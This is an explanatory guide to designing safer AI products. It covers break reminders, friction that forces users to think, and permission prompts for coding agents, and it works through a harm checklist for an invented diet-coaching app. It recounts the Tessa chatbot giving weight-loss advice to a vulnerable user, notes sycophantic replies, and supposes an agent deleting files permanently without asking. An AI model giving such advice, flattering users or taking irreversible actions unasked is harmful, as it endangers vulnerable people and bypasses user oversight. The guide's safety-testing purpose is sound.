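OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's break reminders in August 2025 and said it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared. Users see a note that they have been chatting for a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). No published trial appears to show how many people stop, how soon they return or whether they feel any better.

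The closest evidence comes from studies of phone use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open another app and then lets them cancel. Among 280 participants, actual openings fell by 57% over six weeks. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks.

These results suggest that the effect of a pause before starting may last longer than that of a reminder to stop, although the two studies differed in other ways. People who try an app like One Sec probably already want to use their phones less. Someone absorbed in a conversation may not want to leave, and can dismiss ChatGPT's reminder with one tap. People who reach a hard time limit can switch to another company's chatbot, so a trial of limits would have to measure their total use of chatbots.

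### Making people answer first

A **cognitive forcing function** is friction that forces people to think before they accept an AI's answer. Much of the current research follows an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which were wrong on a quarter of the questions.

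Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw the explanation and, when the AI was uncertain, a percentage showing its confidence. Under the three forcing functions, people had to answer first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation, with or without confidence | Forcing functions |
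|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Friction helped people resist bad suggestions, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It made little difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people with friction were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% without it, so some may have rejected good suggestions. That trade-off is probably worthwhile where a single wrong answer could kill someone, but it is a poor one in a recipe app.

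Showing the AI's confidence worked no better than showing the explanation alone. A confidence percentage helps only if it is low when the AI is wrong and the user knows what to do when it is low. For example, a user who reads "60% confident" beside a medicine dose still doesn't know the right dose.

Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A company could apply the second result by linking an answer about a medicine to the exact sentence in the leaflet rather than the whole leaflet.

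In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks that an AI had already planned and drafted. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

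The questions about assumptions produced the lowest rate of overreliance. That rate was significantly lower than the rate for the "what if" questions, but not significantly lower than the rate for people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The paper's abstract recommends questions about assumptions, but the evidence is too inconsistent for a team to copy them without running its own test. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate.

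In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. All six increased workload, frustration and time, and people took longer with each than when writing alone. They also felt that the writing was more their own.

| Added step | Effect compared with an ordinary chatbot |
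|---|---|
| Write a prompt of at least 20 words | The largest rise in frustration, and 3.4 minutes more on a task that had taken 3.2 |
| Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | The smallest rise in frustration, with no clear gain in remembering the text |
| Get only questions from the chatbot | 3 minutes more, and the largest gain in remembering the text |
| Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | Nearly as much frustration as the 20-word minimum |

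Some participants got around the 20-word minimum by typing strings of single letters or pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies, without doing any of the thinking the rule was meant to encourage. Chen and Gero did not measure mistakes, so their study shows the drawbacks of friction and how people evade it, but not whether it makes anyone safer.

### Why people stop reading confirmations

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. It is a particular problem for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, because they may ask the user's permission before changing a file or running a command. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has learned that reading them is a waste of time.

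The approval rate is a poor measure of whether users read an agent's requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 requests and two of them would delete something the user needs. A user who reads everything approves 998 (99.8%), and a user who reads nothing approves all 1,000 (100%). The rates are almost identical, but only the first user prevented the deletions. As with Nolla's physicians, a more useful test is to plant some harmful requests and count how many of them users reject.

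The best remedy is usually to ask less often. The agent could work on a copy of the files and do anything reversible without permission. If that cut the 1,000 requests to 20, including the two harmful ones, the user should refuse one request in ten and would have a reason to read them all. The risk is that the agent treats a permanent deletion as reversible and goes ahead without asking, so the user has no chance to stop it.

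The wording matters too. A prompt such as "This will permanently delete 340 photos" shows users the consequence of an action they might approve by reflex if asked only "Allow this command?" For the few irreversible actions, the agent could require the user to type the folder's name, which is harder to do without paying attention.

### What a team can rely on

The table compares these measures by what they changed and how long the researchers followed people.

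| Measure | What people believed | What people did or intended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying the chatbot is AI | No detectable change | No detectable change in intentions | One conversation |
| Warning about sycophancy | Slightly less trust in the chatbot | No reliable change in intentions | One conversation |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | Less certain of being right | More willing to repair a conflict | One conversation |
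| Timed "not human" reminder | No trial found | No trial found | None |
| Pause before opening a phone app | Not reported | 57% fewer openings | Six weeks |
| Confidence percentage | No significant change in trust | No better than an explanation alone | One session |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking | No significant change in trust | Followed fewer wrong suggestions | One session |

None of these trials measured an outcome such as an injury, a lost friendship or a diagnosed illness. Longer studies are possible. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes an experiment in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life, and spent less time with friends and family. The article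 does not give the size of these effects, and with so many participants even a small one could be detectable. The experiment didn't test any notices, but a company could repeat it with a third group that gets break reminders.

A disclosure can help a team be honest with people and comply with the law, but on present evidence the team should not lower its estimate of the risk because it has added one. A specific warning about sycophancy may make people a little more wary of the chatbot, but a team that wants them to judge their own conduct more fairly has to change the chatbot's replies. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in a quarrel less often, which suggests a simple test of having the chatbot ask how that person would describe what happened.

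Changes to the model also need testing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots that sought a relationship with the user increased every measure of attachment, but attachment was highest when they did so moderately. If a company reduced this behavior in a companion that showed it strongly, users might therefore become more attached to it.

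Added steps are worthwhile at a few points where a mistake would be serious and the user can check the answer. Asking users for their own answer first suits people who already know something about the task, such as a nurse calculating a dose, but it doesn't help a patient who doesn't know what the dose should be. A chatbot could instead ask that patient to type in the dose printed on the pharmacy label, and refuse to continue if it doesn't match the dose being discussed.

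## A harm checklist worked through for one product

The right place for a limit or an added step depends on the product. Bramble, an invented example, is a phone app that coaches people on meals and exercise. Users chat with the app and photograph their food to find out what is in it. In the first design, they can also upload a picture of themselves to see how they might look after six months of training. The company intends Bramble for adults, but teenagers will want it too. All figures about Bramble below are invented.

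### Tessa, a chatbot that began giving diet tips

Bramble's team can learn from Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, withdrew it in May 2023 because it had given weight-loss advice.

Researchers had originally built Tessa around prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they ran it with 2,409 people and read the conversations at least once a month. Even prewritten replies could be inappropriate. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. The researchers replaced most of the stock praise with neutral wording.

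Tessa's operator, now called Cass, later let the chatbot compose new answers with generative AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of a 2022 systems upgrade covered by NEDA's contract, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

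An early warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. That wording soon disappeared, but Cass and the researchers still disagree about where it came from. Rauws said a second problem, this time with the generative feature, came up in early 2023. Thompson said she did not know what he was referring to. By then NEDA was preparing to close its helpline and promote Tessa.

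In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first issued a statement dismissing her account and later deleted it. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. It also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, but Maxwell's first question was one that any user might ask.

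Much of the advice would have been unremarkable for other adults. In *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, says about chatbots in general that an answer can follow the guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population". Whoever is right about the contract, the specialists who had designed Tessa's replies no longer controlled what it wrote.

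Going back to a script would only partly help. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it already used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments. A team therefore needs to know which parts of a product can produce new output, however the supplier describes the product.

### What Bramble is for, and whom it could affect

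The team begins by stating the product's intended use: "Bramble helps healthy adults plan everyday meals and moderate exercise at home." Marketing has to stay within that use, because an advert promising a waist two sizes smaller would attract people the team did not design for.

Next the team lists everyone the app could affect. Some adult users will have an illness they haven't mentioned, and others will have an eating disorder, diagnosed or not. Some users will be teenagers. Third parties include anyone who eats what a user cooks and anyone who appears in an uploaded photograph.

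Specialists can identify dangers that engineers would probably miss. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about how generative AI could affect people vulnerable to eating disorders. One clinician warned that relaxation exercises that draw attention to the stomach or thighs can upset patients. Another suggested that a teenager could pose as a worried parent, ask which warning signs to look for, and then avoid showing them.

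For foreseeable misuse, the team writes down what people will predictably do:

- A 15-year-old enters a false birth date.
- Someone asks for an extreme diet "for a friend".
- Someone asks how to hide skipped meals from their family.
- Someone with chest pain asks for a harder workout.
- Someone uploads a classmate's photo to make fun of it.

### Eight pathways to harm

Each row in the table starts with the product as first designed, before the team adds any safety boundaries.

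| Pathway | Hazard | Person exposed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | A recipe contains an allergen, or the photo tool misses one | The user, or a guest at the meal | Severe allergic reaction, possibly death |
| Overexertion | A workout is too hard, or the coach urges the user to continue despite symptoms | A user who is unfit, ill or exercising in the heat | Strains, or more rarely collapse |
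| Medicine | A low-carbohydrate or fasting plan | A user who takes insulin | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Eating disorder | Ordinary diet advice, calorie targets or tips for hiding symptoms | A user with an eating disorder, whatever their size | Relapse, malnutrition, delayed treatment |
| Teenage user | A weight-loss plan written for an adult | A teenager who passed as an adult | Too little food while growing, the start of an eating disorder |
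| Dependence | The coach approves or criticises every meal | A user who asks it many times a day | Anxiety about eating without it, withdrawal from shared meals |
| Own edited photo | A picture of the user with an idealised body | A user unhappy with their appearance | Worse body image, more extreme goals |
| Edited photo of someone else | A picture that makes another person look fatter, thinner or undressed | A classmate, colleague or stranger | Humiliation, bullying, distress |

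As in the bromide case, several of these hazards are accurate or well-meant answers that reach the wrong person.

### How multiplying scores can mislead

To decide what to work on first, the team combines three of Microsoft's four rating factors (scale, probability and frequency) into one estimate, the number of cases per million conversations. It then scores both that estimate and the fourth factor, severity, from 1 to 5.

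| Score | Severity | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discomfort | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | Minor injury | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | Injury that needs treatment and heals | 10 to 99 |
| 4 | Lasting injury | 100 to 999 |
| 5 | Possible death | 1,000 or more |

Here are the ratings for two of the rows. The overexertion column covers only strains, because collapse during exercise is far more serious and needs its own rating.

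| | Severe allergic reaction | Strain from overexertion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cases per million conversations | 9 | 150 |
| Severity × likelihood | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Average days of healthy life lost per case | 150 | 7 |
| Total days lost per million conversations | 1,350 | 1,050 |

The scores rank strains above severe allergic reactions, although the reactions cause a greater total loss of healthy life. This happens because the scores shrink the differences in both frequency and severity, but shrink the difference in severity more. Strains are about 17 times as common as severe reactions, and their likelihood score is twice as high. A reaction takes away about 21 times as many days of healthy life as a strain, but its severity score is only about 1.7 times as high.

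A risk matrix is a grid that turns a severity rating and a frequency rating into a priority. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Where severe harms tend to be rare, as they often are, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

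*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second leak would get the higher rating although it loses less than a fifth as much fuel. Krisper explains that such scores give only an order, like places in a race, so multiplying them makes no sense.

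Risk matrices may do less damage in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, where the more severe infections were generally rarer. Every infection rated medium carried a greater risk than those rated low. The error Cox predicted appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections. However, the "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

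Counting days is also an incomplete answer, because the result depends on guesses. The 150-day figure is based on the assumption that about one severe reaction in 100 kills someone who would have lived another 40 years. If the rate were one in 200, strains would account for more lost days in total than severe reactions. A team can seldom tell those two rates apart before launch, so the order of its list should not depend on which one is right.

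Bramble's team therefore adopts a separate rule for severe harm:

Any credible pathway to death, permanent injury or serious mental illness must have its own boundary, test and limit on failures. Good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

The car industry has used a similar rule. Its older method scored each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores, but a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the total. Quality Digest compares two faults that both score 240: one could kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) and the other would only annoy one (3 × 8 × 10). The industry's 2019 handbook dropped the multiplied score, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, and replaced it with priority tables that give severity the most weight.

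Almost anything could kill somebody through a strange enough chain of events, and if every row qualified, the rule would not help set priorities. The team should therefore apply it only when it can write down each step in the chain and explain why an ordinary user might get that far. The first five of Bramble's eight rows clearly pass that test.

### Boundaries, side effects and owners

Each boundary gets one owner, who can switch the feature off without asking the sales team. That should prevent disputes like the one between NEDA and Cass over whether NEDA had agreed to Tessa's upgrade.

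| Pathway | Boundary | Side effect | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Users enter allergies before the first recipe. Separate software blocks matching ingredients. The photo tool never calls a dish allergen-free | Blocks some safe recipes and collects health data | Check every listed ingredient against every allergen, including less obvious names such as tahini for sesame | Food data lead |
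| Overexertion | Questions about health and fitness, a cap on weekly increases, and an immediate stop for chest pain or fainting | Fit users find the plans too easy | Simulated users mention symptoms halfway through, sometimes vaguely | Exercise lead |
| Medicine | No fasting or low-carbohydrate plans for users who take insulin | People without a regular doctor get less help | Mention the medicine by brand name, early in a long chat | Clinical lead |
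| Eating disorder | No calorie targets. Warning signs bring up replies written by clinicians | Adults with a medical reason to lose weight have to go elsewhere | Ask the same question as users of different sizes, sexes and ethnic groups | Eating disorder specialist |
| Teenage user | Age assurance, and no weight-loss plans for anyone who appears to be under 18 | Some adults have to prove their age | Scripted users aged 13 to 17 who never state their age | Youth safety lead |
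| Dependence | No daily streaks or scores for meals. After repeated checks, the coach encourages users to decide for themselves | Less use, and fewer reminders for people who want them | A four-week trial with a comparison group, measuring anxiety and shared meals | Research lead |
| Own edited photo | Remove the body preview | Some users lose a source of motivation | Try to get an edited body through every feature, including chat | Photo lead |
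| Edited photo of someone else | The photo tool accepts only food and returns only text | Rejects some meals with people in the background | Upload portraits, group photos and screenshots, with the subjects' consent | Photo lead |

Removing the body preview makes the app safer for users and for people who have never used it. One of Winecoff and Klyman's interviewees feared that people would edit pictures of already thin celebrities to make them even thinner. Requiring a live selfie would have kept out other people's pictures, but users could still have harmed themselves with previews of their own bodies.

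Eating disorders are harder to design for. Bramble will help anyone plan regular meals, because refusing every question about food would make the app useless and could treat ordinary concerns as symptoms. When a user shows warning signs, Bramble will stop discussing weight loss, switch to replies written by clinicians and encourage the user to seek help.

Scripted chatbots can work in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among people who used one in everyday life. But Tessa was also following a script when it praised the user who had felt best when underweight, so the specialist has to read users' replies and check that the next scripted message still makes sense.

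### What the user sees

The team puts a short description of safe and unsafe uses on the welcome screen and repeats the relevant part when a user raises one of these subjects.

> Bramble is for adults who want ideas for everyday meals and moderate exercise. Use it to plan dinners, replace an ingredient you dislike or put together a short workout. Don't use it to decide whether food is safe for someone with an allergy. In our tests, the photo tool missed an ingredient in 14 of every 100 mixed dishes. Read the label and ask whoever cooked the food. Don't use Bramble to plan meals around insulin or pregnancy. Ask your clinic or pharmacist. Stop exercising at once if you have chest pain, faintness or unusual breathlessness. If you have chest pain or have fainted, call an ambulance. Don't use Bramble to lose weight if you are under 18, or if thoughts about food or your body take up much of your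 day. Talk to a doctor or someone you trust. Bramble can still help you plan regular meals.

The last paragraph describes an experience instead of naming an illness, because people with an eating disorder may not recognise that they have one. For the same reason, the team can't rely on them to follow it. The evidence that warnings work is weak, so the team doesn't lower any rating because of this text.

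### Testing with questions that look harmless

The most dangerous question for Bramble may be an ordinary one about losing weight. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how three AI models handle such questions, using 97 real ones from an online eating disorder forum. They asked each question alone and then with 16 short descriptions of the user.

High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models were given only the question. Answers to users with a low body mass index also scored higher on a 100-point safety scale than answers to users with a high one, by about 15 points in two models and 25 points in the third. People in larger bodies can have severe eating disorders too, so Bramble's team should require equally safe answers for both groups.

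*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) offers another useful design, which combines harmless and risky descriptions of the user with harmless and risky requests to give four types of test. A clinician on the team judged up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts. The models were small ones from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a current product would perform. But a team that used only alarming prompts would have missed the unsafe replies to neutral requests.

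For the teenage row, the team can borrow from *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025), which used scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15, in language simple enough to be believable. The 2023 chatbots it tested often recommended talking to a trusted adult but didn't ask for more information.

Knowing the user's age may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots for weight-loss plans for overweight and obese 15-year-olds, and gave the age in the request. The plans averaged 695 calories a day less than a dietitian's. For the obese teenagers, the dietitian had already cut about 500 calories. Bramble should withhold the plan itself, because a more accurate age check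 would not correct the calories.

Tests need to cover long conversations from the first message. In simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, one group of 4,583 harmful replies encouraged strict control over food. About two thirds came in the first two stages of the simulated user's decline. A test that starts when the user is already in crisis would miss most replies of this kind.

Somebody also has to grade the answers. Wang and colleagues used an AI model for this and compared 628 of its judgements with a clinician's. The model underrated the risk in 18% of them and overrated it in 7%. Bramble's team can use an AI grader to sort answers, but clinicians should grade every test of a severe pathway.

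### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose Bramble passes 300 independent trials in which a user shows signs of an eating disorder. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, or about 1%. A product that fails slightly less often than that could still get a perfect result more than one time in 20, but it would fail nearly 10,000 times in a million such conversations.

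If nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. The statistician Hanley published this shortcut in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
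| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. But they assume that the trials are independent, resemble real use and are graded perfectly. Asking 30 questions ten times each is not the same as running 300 independent trials, because the 30 questions may all miss the same weakness. Repeats are still useful, since *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* found significant inconsistencies when researchers repeated the same diet requests over time. If graders overlook one failure in five, the limit after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

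The team can test some boundaries without sampling. Bramble's recipes use 4,000 ingredients, and its software screens for 14 allergens, so the team can check all 56,000 combinations. This will find every wrong entry in the list, but it won't cover ingredients that a user adds while cooking.

### The launch decision

The team set its limits before it saw any results.

| Feature | Limit set in advance | Result | Decision |
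|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | No wrong entries in the allergen list, and no allergen suggested in 3,000 trials | Six wrong entries, now corrected, and no failures in the trials | Launch, with an extra restriction for severe allergies |
| Meal photos | No dish declared allergen-free in 3,000 trials | No failures | Launch |
| Workouts | No advice to continue after a danger sign in 3,000 trials | Two failures | Delay until a corrected version passes 3,000 new trials |
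| Weight-loss coaching | No unsafe answers in 3,000 trials | Four failures in the first 300 | Leave out |
| Body preview | None, because the team removed it | Not tested | Leave out |

Four failures in 300 is 1.3%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The team stops the trial there, since no later result could bring the feature within its limit. The team needs new test questions for workouts because engineers may have fixed only the two failures they saw.

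The team adds the extra restriction on recipes after estimating the residual risk. Suppose that users with severe allergies ask for 20,000 recipes a month. A failure rate of 0.1%, which the trials can't rule out, would give them 20 dangerous recipes a month. If one in 50 of those went unnoticed and caused a reaction, there could be about five reactions a year. The team decides that this is too many, so these users will get recipes only from a fixed collection that a dietitian has checked, which gives them less variety.

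Before launch, the head of the company signs a page listing the remaining risks, including the possibility that Bramble will miss someone with an eating disorder.

### Monitoring, and when to pause a feature

Tessa's researchers could read nearly every transcript. This took them at most 60 hours over six months, according to Chan and colleagues. Bramble has a million conversations a month, so its reviewers will have to rely on a random sample of 3,000, along with every complaint and every conversation its software flags. The company must remove names from chats before staff read them, and tell users that staff may do so.

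Even if a sample of 3,000 shows no failures, up to about 1,000 a month could go undetected, so complaints are especially valuable. Someone reads each complaint within a working day and tries to reproduce the problem. Nobody may publicly deny a complaint before that attempt, the way NEDA denied Maxwell's.

The team also agrees in advance which events will pause a feature.

| Event | What the owner switches off | What must happen before it returns |
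|---|---|---|
| A credible report that someone needed urgent medical care after following Bramble's advice | The feature involved, on the same day | The clinical lead finds the cause, and the corrected version passes new trials |
| One confirmed case of weight-loss advice to a minor or to someone with signs of an eating disorder | All chat about diet | The specialist reviews similar conversations and approves the correction |
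| Anyone obtains an edited picture of a person's body | All photo uploads | The photo lead closes that route and looks for others |
| A supplier or engineer changes the model or its instructions without full testing | The new version, with the old one restored | The new version passes every test |
| Reviews fall two weeks behind, or an owner leaves without a replacement | New sign-ups | Reviews are up to date and every boundary has an owner |

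The fourth rule would have applied to Tessa's upgrade in 2022, months before Maxwell tried it. The rule works only if the company finds out about a change, so Bramble's contract requires its supplier to give 30 days' notice. The team also runs a small set of test questions every night, in case the supplier forgets.

A single report triggers the first rule, and some reports will be mistaken or malicious. The team accepts this because a needless pause usually means a few days without service. Milder problems, such as dull recipes or plans that are too easy, don't trigger a pause.

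Pausing a service can itself hurt people who rely on it. When NEDA took Tessa down while closing its helpline, Ostroff asked what would happen to all the people who had used them. So Bramble will keep its checked recipes and a list of helplines available while the chat is off, and tell users why it is off.

### The checklist on one page

1. Who is the product for, what does it help them do, and under what conditions?
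2. Who else will use it, and whom could it affect without their ever opening it?
3. What will people predictably do with it that we don't intend?
4. For each hazard, who encounters it and what injury could follow?
5. Could an answer that is right for most people injure this person?
6. Which harms would take months to appear?
7. How severe is each harm, and how many people could suffer it?
8. Could it cause death, permanent injury or serious mental illness? If so, what separate limit must it meet?
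9. Can we remove the hazard by changing the design?
10. If not, what will stop, slow or redirect the user, and at what point?
11. Whom could that boundary hurt or exclude?
12. Who owns the boundary, and can that person switch the feature off?
13. Do we tell users about the danger and what to do instead, at the moment they need to know?
14. Do our adverts encourage any use that we warn against?
15. What test result will stop the launch, and did we choose it in advance?
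16. Have we tested ordinary questions, long conversations and different kinds of users?
17. How many independent trials did we run, and what failure rate could they have missed?
18. Who checked the graders?
19. What risk remains, and who has accepted it in writing?
20. Who reads conversations and complaints, and how soon?
21. Which events will pause a feature, and what will users have in the meantime?
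22. Which changes to the product, its users or its suppliers will send us back to question 1?
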